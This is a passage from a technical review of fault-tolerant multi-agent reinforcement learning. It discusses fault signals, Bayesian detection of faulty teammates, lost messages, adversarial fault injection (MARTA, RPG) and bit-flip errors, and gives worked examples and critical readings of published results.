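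Memory added only about four points, and the gap was similar when the thrusters failed partway through an episode (64.7% with memory against 61.0% without). This is probably because the robot observes its own position and speed, so it can correct its course whatever caused the drift. Knowing the true thruster state added another 12 points on average, and 28 points when all four faulty thrusters were dead.

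The second row shows that a policy can have memory and train with faults without any benefit. If the critic has no information about a fault, its estimates can't distinguish a bad action from a good one spoiled by a dead thruster, so the policy gets a poor training signal. This is the same credit assignment problem, within a single robot. It may be harder in teams, because a dead thruster affects a robot's own observations almost at once, while a teammate's crash out of sight may not change what the others observe.

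### A team that receives a fault signal

Shi and colleagues built their method for teams whose members do receive a signal. In the chase described at the start, they first tested a MADDPG team trained without faults. The team completed the task in 87.2% of episodes when every robot worked and in 38.2% when the second robot failed at step 5.

One method trains the team with faults and marks the broken robot in the networks' inputs. In the critic's input, it replaces every number in the broken robot's observation with one value far outside the normal range and sets the robot's action to zero. In a healthy robot's input, the broken teammate's status changes to "fault". If the others may still need to find the broken robot, its recorded position stays where it broke down. Otherwise, the out-of-range value replaces the position too.

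Such extreme inputs can disrupt a network's training, so Shi and colleagues add *attention*, which lets a network compute how much weight to give each part of its input. The critic encodes each agent's observation and action as a list of numbers. From these it derives a "query" *q*ᵢ for agent *i* and a "key" *k*ⱼ for each agent *j*, and sets the weight that *i* gives to *j* at

wᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ᵣ)

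The weights add up to 1, so any weight the broken robot loses goes to the others. The policies use the same mechanism to weigh teammates, obstacles and the target.

The third part of the method chooses which experiences the team learns from. MADDPG stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. Steps from before a fault are plentiful and similar, while steps after a fault vary with which robot failed and when. Shi and colleagues therefore rank the stored steps from largest to smallest by the network's current error on them, and sample step *i* with a probability proportional to (1/rank *i*)^κ. With κ = 1, the step with the largest error is sampled ten times as often as the step ranked tenth. They adjust the size of each update to offset the bias this introduces.

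Although this rule makes no reference to faults, it came to favour the steps that follow them. For the first 40,000 episodes, the networks sampled post-fault steps about as often as chance would predict. The rate then rose to nearly 30% above chance, presumably because the team had mastered the ordinary chase and its remaining errors came after a fault. The rule suits robots that stop when they fail, as these do. If a faulty teammate acted at random instead, some errors would stay large however long the team trained, and the rule might keep sampling steps from which the networks could learn little more.

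Shi and colleagues tested the trained team with faults at different times, in 2,000 episodes each.

| Step at which a robot fails | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 15 | 79.8% |
| 20 | 80.8% |
| 25 | 84.6% |
| No fault | 84.1% |

With 2,000 episodes, the standard error of each figure is a little under one percentage point, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. If this chase was like the earlier one, which ended at step 23, many episodes would have been over before the robot failed at step 25, so the result for that step is weak evidence about the effect of faults.

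Shi and colleagues do not name the task behind the table, so the 78.9% and the ordinary team's 38.2% may not come from matching tests, although a robot fails at step 5 in both. The same doubt applies to the apparent loss of about 3 points from making the team robust. Even if the tests match, the apparent adaptation gain of about 41 points combines the effects of training with faults, the marks in the inputs, attention and possibly the new sampling rule.

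Their other comparisons separate some of these. They trained ordinary MADDPG with faults in three tasks. Its average came close to the full method's in only one of them, where the robots have to share out landmarks to cover. They also tried giving each robot three critics, one for normal operation and one for the failure of each teammate. This did better than the full method in one case and worse in the rest. Removing attention from either the critic or the policy usually lowered the results. In the hardest task, robots patrol an area until an enemy disables one of them, and the others then go after the enemy. Without the new sampling rule, the team learned hardly any useful strategy for this task. All of these results come from four training runs per method.

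Switching is clear in a task where the third robot carries something valuable and, if it breaks down, the second has to fetch it before the chase can go on. In one episode, with the weights fixed throughout, the third robot failed at step 10. The second turned back, with all of its policy's attention on the broken robot's position, and the first turned back too to stay in radio range. When the second reached the broken robot at step 24, its attention moved to the target, and the two working robots caught the target at step 50.

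### How much depends on the signal?

Shi and colleagues say their method detects faults automatically, but its inputs already mark the faults. Their experiments remove attention and the sampling rule one at a time but never remove these marks, so they do not show how the team would perform without the marks.

The status entry also shows whether a silent teammate has broken down or is out of range, which real robots would have to work out for themselves. They normally can't tell the difference from silence alone, and it matters because it makes sense to wait for a teammate that is merely far away. A heartbeat message, which each robot sends at regular intervals to show that it is running, would not resolve this, nor would it reveal a faulty controller in a robot whose radio still works.

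A simple experiment would measure the value of the status entry by training the same team without it, and again with an entry that is sometimes wrong. A missed fault should leave the team carrying on as if it were complete, while a false alarm should make it abandon a working member. If faults are rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is fairly accurate. For example, if 1% of robots have failed and a detector is right 95% of the time about both working and broken ones, 84% of its alarms are false.

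An older study comes closer to detection without a signal. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gave three agents three landmarks to cover, but only one agent saw the landmarks' true positions. The others received false ones, and nothing in the inputs marked whose information was right. When the reliable agent changed from episode to episode, a team with attention scored −42.75 on average. A team given the best possible rule for sharing information scored −43.44, and one that simply pooled all observations scored −51.42. (Scores closer to zero are better.)

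This suggests that agents using attention can learn from experience which teammates to trust. But Geng and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the trained policies receive teammates' observations or only the critic does, so it is unclear what the agents could have detected at test time. In the version where the reliable agent could change within an episode, it was always the one nearest the centre of the map, so its position was enough to identify it.

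### Inferring a fault from behaviour

A team that gets no signal when a member fails can still watch what its members do. Li and colleagues (2023) study *Byzantine* faults, in which a faulty member may do anything and the others don't know which member it is. They treat detecting these faults from members' behavior as a problem of updating beliefs.

At the start of each episode, every agent *i* receives a hidden *type* θᵢ, which is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is faulty. A faulty agent's policy chooses actions as usual, but a second policy π̂ replaces them before they take effect. The others know only the *prior* p(θ), which is how likely each combination of types is before anyone has acted. Write V_θ(s) for the team's expected return from state *s* when the types are θ, and H for an agent's history. Li and colleagues distinguish two aims:

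- An *ex ante* robust policy maximises the average over the prior, E_p(θ)[ min_π̂ V_θ(s) ].
- An *ex interim* robust policy maximises the average over the current belief, E_p(θ|H)[ min_π̂ V_θ(s) ].

For both ex ante and ex interim policies, the minimum means that faulty agents do as much damage as they can. An agent with an ex ante policy keeps its initial weights on the possible types, while one with an ex interim policy revises them as it sees more.

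The two-task example shows what this is worth. There, a working agent should check its partner's task only if the chance that the partner has crashed is above 20%. Suppose that the prior chance is 10%, and that the agent can glimpse its partner now and then. A working partner is making progress in 80% of glimpses, and a crashed one, which moves at random, appears to in 20%. If the agent sees no progress, Bayes' rule gives

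P(crashed | no progress) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The probability that the member has failed rises to 64% after a second glimpse without progress and to 88% after a third. If the first glimpse shows progress, the probability falls from 10% to under 3%.

An agent that acts on the prior never checks, because 10% is below the threshold. An agent that updates its belief checks after a single bad glimpse. It earns the 5 points for the partner's task in 8% of episodes and loses 1 point for checking in 26%, so on average it gains 0.14 points over never checking. With three glimpses, the gain rises to 0.26. An agent told about every crash would gain 0.40, so the signal adds 0.40 points for an agent that sees nothing and only 0.14 for one that has had three glimpses.

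### What the theorem assumes

As mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy *weakly dominates* (does at least as well as) the ex ante one as time goes to infinity, whatever the true types are. Because the types are fixed, every step adds evidence about them. If there are finitely many combinations of types and each has a prior above zero, Bayes' rule moves the belief towards the true combination. The ex interim policy then maximises the return for the true types, so the ex ante policy cannot do better.

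Each assumption excludes some real faults. If a combination of failures has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the agents observe, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. In their experiments, Li and colleagues train with no faulty agent in half the episodes and exactly one in the other half. Two simultaneous failures therefore have a prior of zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee when they occur.

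An agent that assumes fixed types can't account for robots that break down partway through, like those in the chase. Suppose the partner in the example above works normally for ten glimpses and then crashes. By then, the agent puts the odds that it has crashed at about one in 9.4 million. It takes 11 bad glimpses in a row to bring that belief back above 20%, although one would have been enough at the start. Letting types change fixes this. If the agent allows for a 1% chance of a crash between one glimpse and the next, its belief never falls so low, and two bad glimpses are enough.

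The proof also assumes that faulty behaviour looks different from cooperative behaviour. Random movement does, but an attacker could cooperate until a decisive moment, and the team would have no evidence against it until it had already done harm. Finally, the result holds in the limit of a long episode, and a team may lose a StarCraft battle before its agents can tell whether a member has failed.

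An agent's belief is a function of its history, so a policy with full memory that maximised its average return from the start of the episode would already behave as if it updated a belief, at least against faults that follow a fixed pattern. The main reason to compute the belief explicitly is that it may make the right behaviour easier to learn.

### The belief network in practice

Exact updating needs the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent does not have. Li and colleagues instead train a recurrent belief network to estimate the types from an agent's observations, using the simulator's record of which agent is faulty as the correct answer at every training step. The network's estimate is an input to the policy. At the same time, they train a separate adversary to do as much harm as possible through the faulty agent. The adversary gets more updates than the team so that the team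 always faces a strong opponent. They freeze both the policy and the belief network before testing.

This method, EIR-MAPPO, is built on MAPPO and was tested in three tasks: a two-player matrix game, a cooperative food-gathering task, and a StarCraft battle of four Marines against three. In the main test, a new adversary was trained against each finished team, taking over each agent in turn, with five training seeds per method. In all three tasks, EIR-MAPPO scored close to the highest reward possible under attack, and without an attack it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Averaged over a wider set of disturbances that included random actions and false observations, it scored 5.81% higher than the competing methods in the matrix game, 5.88% higher in food gathering and 25.45% higher in StarCraft.

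The matrix game shows why it helps a player to know whether its partner is cooperative or adversarial. Over 100 rounds, two players score by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If both cooperate, they can score every time. Against an adversary that can predict its choices, a player does best by choosing at random, which scores half the time. A player that treats every partner as a possible adversary therefore gives up points with cooperative partners, but one that trusts every partner scores nothing against adversaries.

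In the StarCraft battle, the competitor closest to EIR-MAPPO was a version of it trained against the same kind of adversary but without the belief network. In one episode, its compromised soldier walked towards the enemy. Two wounded soldiers retreated as though help were coming, and a third, weaker one was left exposed and died. EIR-MAPPO's soldiers, by contrast, concentrated their fire, and a healthy one moved forward to shield the wounded.

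Li and colleagues also trained an ideal version that received the true types, and EIR-MAPPO was about as robust under the main attack. In these tasks, telling a team who was faulty helped little when it could work this out itself. By contrast, the floating robot gained 12 points from being given the true state of its thrusters. The difference may be that an adversary trying to do the most damage is easy to recognise.

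Comparing EIR-MAPPO with the version that has no belief network does not isolate the effect of estimating types. According to the published settings, every MAPPO-based method has a policy network without memory, and only EIR-MAPPO adds a recurrent belief network. Removing the belief network therefore also removes the team's memory, so the advantage could come from estimating types or simply from having memory. A version with a recurrent policy but no estimate of types would separate the two explanations.

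Identifying the faulty member may also be unnecessary. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a team under one central policy, in which a fixed but unknown group of members can see the planned actions and replace their own. Its method aims to learn a policy that withstands these members without identifying them. Such a team is more like one that always checks than one that switches.

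### When messages go missing

A team can partly detect a fault when messages are lost. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members share their observations over an unreliable link. At each step, an agent receives a given teammate's observation with probability *p*, the communication level. In each test episode, *p* takes a random value between 0 and 1 that the agents do not know.

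One study compared several ways of preparing a team for missing messages. The first team trains with perfect communication, and zeros replace any missing observations at test time. The second trains with messages dropped at random and replaced with zeros. The third does the same but also receives a flag for each missing observation. The fourth, MARO, trains its policies with perfect communication and learns a separate recurrent model that predicts how every agent's observation will change from one step to the next. At test time, each agent fills in missing observations with its own predictions.

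The table gives average returns (higher is better) for three of the six tasks. In "Hear and See", one agent knows the goal's position but not its own, and the other sees both agents but not the goal. In "Split axes", one agent sees horizontal positions and the other vertical ones.

| Task and algorithm | Perfect links in training, zeros in testing | Messages dropped in training | Dropped, with flags | MARO |
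|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear and See, QMIX | −67.4 | −29.2 | −29.1 | −28.8 |
| Hear and See, MAPPO | −82.2 | −32.4 | −30.9 | −31.4 |
| Split axes, QMIX | −201.2 | −157.2 | −154.5 | −145.7 |
| Split axes, MAPPO | −221.5 | −181.1 | −163.5 | −161.2 |
| Food gathering, QMIX | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Food gathering, MAPPO | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The adaptation gain, which is the difference between the first two columns of results, was positive in 18 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm. The exceptions all involved MAPPO or its version without a shared critic, and in food gathering the practice almost completely ruined learning. Each figure comes from three training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

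The flags directly test whether a fault signal helps, and here they helped little overall. They raised the average in 13 of the 24 combinations, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in two. The clearest benefit was in the task with split axes, where all four algorithms improved. The overall benefit was probably small because a row of zeros already looks unlike a real observation, so the flag repeats what the network can see. Similarly, in teams of language models, a silent colleague did much less harm than one that gave a misleading answer.

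MARO's policies were trained without lost messages, yet MARO did as well as or better than every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations. This is an exception to the rule that a team has to train with a fault to handle it. MARO's predictions turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one, so the policy can act as usual. MARO fell short only in food gathering, with QMIX and with independent Q-learners. When Santos and colleagues dropped messages in MARO's training as well, its scores there rose from 0.44 to 0.60 and from 0.35 to 0.52, level with the best of the others. The same change made MARO worse in some other settings, so they recommend testing on each task whether to drop messages in training.

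How well the method works also depends on why a teammate has gone silent, because its model learned how working agents behave. If only the radio has failed, the predictions should stay useful for a while. If the robot itself has broken down, the model will still predict that it is moving towards its goal, and the other robots will act as if it were about to arrive.

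## Does training on one kind of fault protect against another?

Most of the gains described so far come from tests in which a team faces the same kind of fault it trained with. Designers rarely know in advance how a robot will fail, so the faults that occur in use will often differ from those in training. Among teams that trained without faults, those that withstand one type of disturbance do not reliably withstand another. The protection gained from training with disturbances can be just as specific, as Lee and colleagues found when they disabled soldiers in teams that had trained with other kinds.

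How well training on one kind of fault protects against another depends partly on how researchers choose the training faults. They can draw faults at random, let an adversary do as much harm as possible at every step, or have the adversary attack only at the steps it chooses.

### Random, constant and selective faults

Random faults need no extra learning, but many occur when they make no difference, and the most damaging ones may rarely occur. Random faults can also be too rare to change what the team learns. In the earlier example with two agents and two tasks, a team trained with crashes in 10% of episodes still learned policy S, in which neither agent checks its partner's work.

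Constant worst-case training goes to the other extreme. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), most research on unreliable actions in teams prepares for the worst case in this way. A well-known example is M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG. When an agent learns the value of an action, M3DDPG shifts every other agent's action slightly in the direction that most lowers that value:

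*a*ⱼ′ = *a*ⱼ − α ∂*Q*ᵢ/∂*a*ⱼ

Here *Q*ᵢ is agent *i*'s estimate of its return and α sets the size of the shift. Agent *i* therefore learns as if all the others were slightly hostile at every step. This training lowers the value it places on actions that depend on a partner, such as waiting beside a tree that takes two agents to fell, which helps explain why constant interference tends to make teams too cautious. Mguni and colleagues add that the learner puts effort into defending against failures that hardly matter.

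Selective training lets the adversary decide when a fault is worthwhile. Suppose that in the two-task example an adversary may crash one agent, but loses *c* points each time. With *c* = 2, it gains by crashing an agent in a team that plays S, because the return falls by 5, but not in a team that plays C, where both agents check each other's work. Training should settle between the two policies, where a crash lowers the return by exactly 2.

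| Faults in training | What the team learns | Return without a crash | Return with one agent crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in 10% of episodes | S | 10 | 5 |
| One crash in every episode | C | 8 | 9 |
| Selective, with *c* = 2 | S and C half the time each | 9 | 7 |

In this example, *c* is the loss per crash that remains after training. At *c* = 0, the team would earn 8.33 with or without a crash, and at *c* = 5 or above, it would never check.

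### MARTA: an adversary that pays for each fault

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, turned this idea into a training method called MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm). They presented the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The two fault-causing components mentioned earlier are the *Switcher*, which picks the agent and the moment, and the *Adversary*, which takes over that agent's actions. Each step of training goes as follows:

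1. Every agent proposes an action, and the Adversary proposes a replacement for each.
2. The Switcher picks either "no fault" or one of the *N* agents.
3. If it picks agent *i*, the simulator carries out the Adversary's action for *i* and the other agents' own actions.
4. The team learns to raise the return, and the Adversary learns to lower it.
5. The Switcher also learns to lower the return, but pays *c* for each faulty step.

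The Switcher therefore minimises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( *R*(*s*ₜ, **a**ₜ) + *c Iₜ* ) ]

where *Iₜ* is 1 if an agent is faulty at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The Adversary can act at random, to imitate an agent that has lost its sensors, or choose the most harmful actions. In Traffic Junction, a task in which simulated cars cross a grid without colliding, the Switcher learned to cause most of its faults at the intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave.

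In MARTA's published settings, a fault has a 50% to 95% chance of ending at each step, so the average fault lasts one to two steps. Zhao and colleagues' crashes, by contrast, last the whole episode.

A suitable *c* is hard to choose because it depends on the scale of the rewards. A variant called MARTA-B replaces *c* with a fixed number of malfunctions. The Switcher's state includes the number left, so it can learn to save malfunctions for the moments when they do the most harm.

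### What the theorems cover

Mguni and colleagues prove that this game has a single minimax value, *V*\*, which is the best the team can guarantee itself against the most damaging Switcher. They also prove that a form of Q-learning converges to it. This matters for faults that the team never met, because a minimax policy π\* gives a guarantee against every fault pattern *f* that the Switcher could have chosen:

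J(π\*, *f*) ≥ *V*\* − *cK*

where *K* is the expected number of faulty steps, with later ones discounted. The two-task example has *V*\* = 9 and *c* = 2, so one crash leaves a return of at least 7. A small *c* makes the guarantee nearly independent of how many faults occur, but usually lowers *V*\* itself, because the team has to prepare for more of them.

The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. It doesn't cover simultaneous failures, because the Switcher can disable only one agent at a time. The proof also uses the best joint action for the true state and lets the healthy agents choose their actions after the faulty agent's action is set. Real agents see only part of the state and act at the same time.

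The convergence proofs cover learners that store a separate value for every state and action, and learners that estimate values as a weighted sum of fixed features. For the weighted sum, the error of the final estimate is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow, or about seven times with the published discount factor of γ = 0.99. The teams in the experiments learned with deep neural networks, which neither proof covers, so their robustness has to be judged from the tests.

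### How much MARTA helped

Mguni and colleagues ran tests at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the same agent malfunctions in every episode. At the middle level, the malfunctioning agent is redrawn at random at each step, from the same distribution in training and testing. At the hardest level, several agents can malfunction at once, and both the choice of agents and the fault rate differ from training.

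The main reported gains come from the two matched bands. The table shows average final returns over three training seeds for QMIX with and without MARTA. The fault rate is the chance of a malfunction at each step.

| Task | Agents | Faulty agent | Fault rate | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | 6 | Always the same | 10% | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% |
| Food gathering | 4 | Redrawn each step | 20% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% |
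| Pursuit | 4 | Always the same | 10% | 395.3 | 479.8 | 21.4% |
| StarCraft, three Marines | 3 | Redrawn each step | 20% | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, two Stalkers and three Zealots | 5 | Redrawn each step | 20% | 4.87 | 6.08 | 24.8% |
| StarCraft, eight Marines | 8 | Redrawn each step | 20% | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% |

The three StarCraft battles had the same fault rate, yet the gain ranged from 9.3% to 114.9%. One reason is that a malfunction affects a third of a three-Marine team but only an eighth of an eight-Marine team. Mguni and colleagues note that small teams have less spare capacity. The percentages also exaggerate the difference because the ordinary three-Marine team scored so little. In points, the gain was 1.31 with three Marines and 1.21 with the Stalkers and Zealots.

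Even with MARTA, the three-Marine team did badly, averaging 2.45 points. A victory earns 20 points in the benchmark's default scoring, so if Mguni and colleagues kept that scoring, the team won at most about one battle in eight.

Some of the gains are also uncertain because each result comes from only three seeds. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives p ≈ 0.03 for the gain with three Marines and p ≈ 0.3 for the gain with eight. VDN's largest gain, 116.7% with three Marines, has p ≈ 0.2 because its results varied so much between seeds (2.57 ± 3.14 without MARTA and 5.57 ± 1.74 with it). However, all 12 comparisons favoured MARTA, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. In Traffic Junction, MARTA slowed QMIX's learning at first, but QMIX ended with a higher return.

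### What the gains measure

The ordinary teams apparently trained with faults too, so these percentages compare two kinds of fault training and do not measure adaptation gain, the benefit of training with faults over training without them. In the published settings, both groups are in the matched bands, where training and testing share the same fault distribution. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the ordinary learners trained with random malfunctions and MARTA with worst-case ones. It is less clear whether both groups faced the same malfunctions in the test. If each faced the kind it trained with, MARTA had the harder test and the percentages understate its advantage.

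The same version sets the cost *c* to zero unless stated otherwise. The Switcher then gains nothing by withholding a fault, because a worst-case Adversary can always copy the healthy agent's action and so do at least as much harm as no fault. This makes MARTA in principle close to the constant adversary it was meant to replace, although it still targets one agent at a time. Some of its advantage over random faults may therefore come from more harmful faults rather than better timing.

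The earlier comparison with randomly timed malfunctions separates these explanations better. It favours the learned Switcher, which suggests that timing matters. To isolate the effect of timing, both versions would need to cause the same number of faulty steps, since a learned Switcher with no penalty for interrupting could interrupt more often.

Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with EIR, Li and colleagues' method for estimating which teammate is faulty. They found that the two performed about equally well when the test faults matched those in training, but MARTA did better when the faults differed.

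One possible explanation is that the hardest band breaks EIR's assumptions of a single faulty agent and a fixed type. MARTA's teams also trained with one faulty agent at a time, but the faulty agent could change from step to step, as it does in the hardest band. MARTA may have done better because its training was closer to the shifted test. Testing both methods with a shift that resembles neither one's training, such as a teammate that stops permanently halfway through, could separate this effect from the benefit of selecting faults.

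In Traffic Junction, MARTA's return was still lower in shifted tests than in matched ones at the various values of *c*. Except for the averages in the table, the results come from checkpoints chosen under the same malfunctions used in the test, which weakens shifted tests in particular.

### False readings on a motorway

A study of simulated cars shows in more detail how training on one set of faults carries over to others. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained four automated cars to merge from a slip road and a main road into one lane. Each car observes its own state and those of up to four neighbours. When a fault occurs, one car observes the wrong position and speed for one neighbour. The simulator picks both cars at random, but a learned *fault injector* sets the size and direction of the error,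 within a limit, to lower the cars' total reward.

Shi and colleagues compared three methods: MADDPG, a version whose critics receive the true observations during training, and a full version that adds a memory network to detect false readings and estimate the true ones. They trained each method once with random errors and once with an injector that learned alongside the cars. They then fixed each set of policies and trained a new injector to attack it. The table shows the average reward under the new injector (higher is better).

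| Method | Trained with random errors | Trained with a learned injector |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −4.91 | −5.21 |
| True observations for the critics | −5.56 | −2.32 |
| True observations and fault detection | −5.72 | −1.63 |

Training with random errors gave almost no protection against deliberately chosen ones. The full method scored −0.14 under random errors and −5.72 under the new injector, which chose its errors, even though both kinds of error affected the same readings and had the same limit. Under the new injector, the method did slightly worse than plain MADDPG.

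Practice with a learned injector improved two of the methods by 3 to 4 points but did not improve MADDPG. As with the robot that had faulty thrusters, this is probably because a critic that receives only false readings cannot distinguish a bad decision from bad information. The right-hand column covers only the best of six training runs for each method, so the improvements may be somewhat overstated, but the case against MADDPG is stronger because even its best run did not improve.

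Training on learned errors did not fully prepare the cars for random ones either. All three methods scored lower under random errors than under the injector they had trained with. For the full method, the reward was −0.63 under random errors and 0.17 under its own injector, and 10.4% and 6.8% of runs, respectively, had a collision. Since random errors did more harm, the injector had not found the worst possible errors. Presumably the cars had learned to handle the errors it produced, and it had not yet found others that would hurt them.

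The worst case also depends on what the adversary is trained to minimise. The reward in this task combines collisions with delay, and the new injector did much of its damage through delay. Against plain MADDPG trained with random errors, it increased the average merging time from 17.39 to 18.45 steps, while the collision rate fell from 21.2% to 18.4%. A designer who cares mainly about collisions should reward the injector for causing them, because otherwise it may train the cars to avoid delay instead.

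The memory network flagged 9,296 of the injector's 9,708 false readings and only 37 of 59,748 true ones, and its estimates cut the average position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres. Errors that large are easy to detect because they make a neighbouring car appear to jump. In an example where the error instead grew by one metre per step, the network flagged it only three steps later. A sensor that drifts slowly could therefore mislead a car for some time before this kind of check detected the fault.

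### Practising against several adversaries

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness more generally in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, arguing that existing adversarial training methods often overfit to the false observations they train with. They propose training against an adversary whose behaviour is partly random. Teams trained this way withstood various kinds of false observation in StarCraft and driving tasks, and also did well when observations were accurate.

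A team cannot know what an attacker will be trying to achieve, so Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, model a continuous range of adversaries with different aims instead of one that minimises the team's return. For example, an attacker who wants two particular robots to collide may behave quite differently from one who wants to delay the whole job.

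Training on many faults of one class does not guarantee protection against another class. For example, a team trained against many kinds of false reading has never had a teammate that stops moving.

### When an adversary leaves nothing to learn

Worst-case training has another problem in cooperative tasks, because a teammate who tries to make the team lose can often make success impossible. The learner then has nothing to learn from, as in the impossible mazes described earlier. In a game such as chess, by contrast, an opponent who tries to win creates positions from which the learner can improve.

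Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*, because the adversary acts against the reward it shares with its partner. In their example game, the learner chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. The pair earns 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. An adversary in the partner's role will always choose E, so the learner earns −1 with either A or B and has no reason to prefer one.

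Their solution requires the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. E is never a best response, so the adversary can no longer choose it. It can still choose D when the learner favours A, because D is a best response to a partner who plays B. This teaches the learner to play B more often. Training ends with the learner choosing A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

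Checking this condition directly would be impractical, because it would mean searching through all possible partners. Lauffer and colleagues' method, *Rational Policy Gradient* (RPG), uses a third agent called a *manipulator*:

1. The adversary trains with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, and learns to score as highly as possible with it.
2. The manipulator calculates how a change in its own behaviour would alter what the adversary learns next.
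3. It changes its behaviour so that the adversary learns habits that work with the manipulator but fail with the learner.
4. The learner trains with the adversary and adapts to those habits.
5. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

The adversary also trains a little with the learner. Otherwise, the manipulator could make the adversary fail just by leaving it unprepared for the learner's behaviour.

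Lauffer and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour. With plain adversarial training, the adversary learned to collect no coins, and the learner's average reward was 0.0 in training and in every later test. With RPG, the learner earned 0.65 during training and between 0.72 and 0.88 against new rational adversaries. Agents trained only with copies of themselves earned 0.98 with their usual partner, but 0.16 against the stronger of the two rational attacks.

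PAIRED, which relies on regret alone, worked for mazes but earned a training reward of only 0.13 here. Unlike a maze, a teammate can cooperate with one learner and sabotage the other, which produces high regret without teaching anything useful. When Lauffer and colleagues added a manipulator to PAIRED, the training reward rose to 0.93.

RPG can also find weaknesses in a finished policy. In one Overcooked kitchen, a cook scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The cook had learned to walk around its partner clockwise, and the adversary walked anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Ordinary adversarial methods also produced very low scores in this kitchen, but their agents did so by standing in front of the plates.

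### Are real faults rational?

The anticlockwise cook resembles some real problems. A replacement robot from another manufacturer, or one running newer software, may be competent but have different habits. Such a policy is a best response to some partner, so RPG should provide useful practice for working with it.

Broken teammates mostly do not fit the condition. A robot that moves at random because its controller has failed is not responding to anyone, and its movement would not help any useful partner. Whether a stopped robot fits depends on the task. In the two-task example, standing still is a best response to a partner who plays C, because that partner will finish both tasks and the return will be 9 whether or not the robot moves. In the lumberjack task, every step subtracts from the reward, so a healthy agent that could help fell a tree sooner should not stand still.

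Taken literally, the condition also allows more than Lauffer and colleagues intend. Collecting no coins is a best response to a partner that collects none, because neither agent can score while the other collects nothing. The formal definition therefore does not rule out the sabotage that ruined plain adversarial training in the coin game. The training procedure has to prevent it, and the adversary's practice with the learner probably helps.

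For breakdowns, a more suitable restriction is that the healthy agents can still achieve something, even if the faulty agent's behavior makes no sense. Limiting the number, length or frequency of faults can ensure this. MARTA uses brief faults in one agent at a time, and EIR leaves half of its training episodes free of faults.

The coin game could not have tested whether RPG helps with breakdowns, because an agent cannot score there alone. When the partner collected no coins, every learner earned zero, including those trained with RPG. A better test would use a task that one agent can finish alone, though slowly, such as the grid with two buttons, and compare RPG with ordinary crash training when the partner stops.

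## What happens when the fault strikes the learning process itself?

In the experiments described so far, a teammate stopped, a sensor gave false readings or a message went missing. The learning algorithm itself kept working as designed, even where a randomly acting teammate disturbed QMIX's value estimates. A fault during training can also damage the learner. For example, a memory error can change one of a policy's parameters, or an agent can send a corrupted update to the others. The team then loses part of what it had learned and has to relearn it.

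Later training updates can often repair a corrupted policy, because each one moves it towards actions that earn more reward, whatever caused the corruption. After training there are no more updates, so a corrupted policy stays corrupted until someone reloads an intact copy.

### Bit errors

A policy network consists of numbers called *weights*, which a computer stores as bits. Suppose a weight takes up eight bits and has the value 3, stored as 00000011. If a fault flips the last bit, the value becomes 2 and the policy hardly changes. If it flips the second bit from the left, the value becomes 67.

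The *bit error rate* is the share of bits that are wrong. The drone policies discussed below take up 1.1 megabytes, or about 8.8 million bits, so a bit error rate of 0.01% means about 880 wrong bits.

A *transient* fault comes from a brief disturbance, such as a particle strike, and lasts until the program next writes to that part of the memory. A *permanent* fault, usually a manufacturing defect, holds a bit at 0 or 1 however often the program rewrites it. Later training updates can therefore overwrite a transient fault but can only work around a permanent one.

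Experimenters can corrupt the stored numbers before a run starts (*static injection*) or during it (*dynamic injection*). Static injection is enough to test a finished policy, because its weights don't change. During training, every update rewrites the weights, so a transient fault has to be injected dynamically.

### A single learner

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, trained a single simulated agent to cross a grid with obstacles, using either a table of Q-values or a neural network. They repeated each fault test 1,000 times. A low rate of transient errors early in training made almost no difference to the final success rate, but higher rates late in training did lasting damage.

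Late faults do more damage mainly because they leave little time for repair. When the errors struck in episode 900, near the end of the normal schedule, and training continued past that schedule, both kinds of agent returned to a success rate above 95%. The agents with a table needed about twice as many episodes to recover as those with a network.

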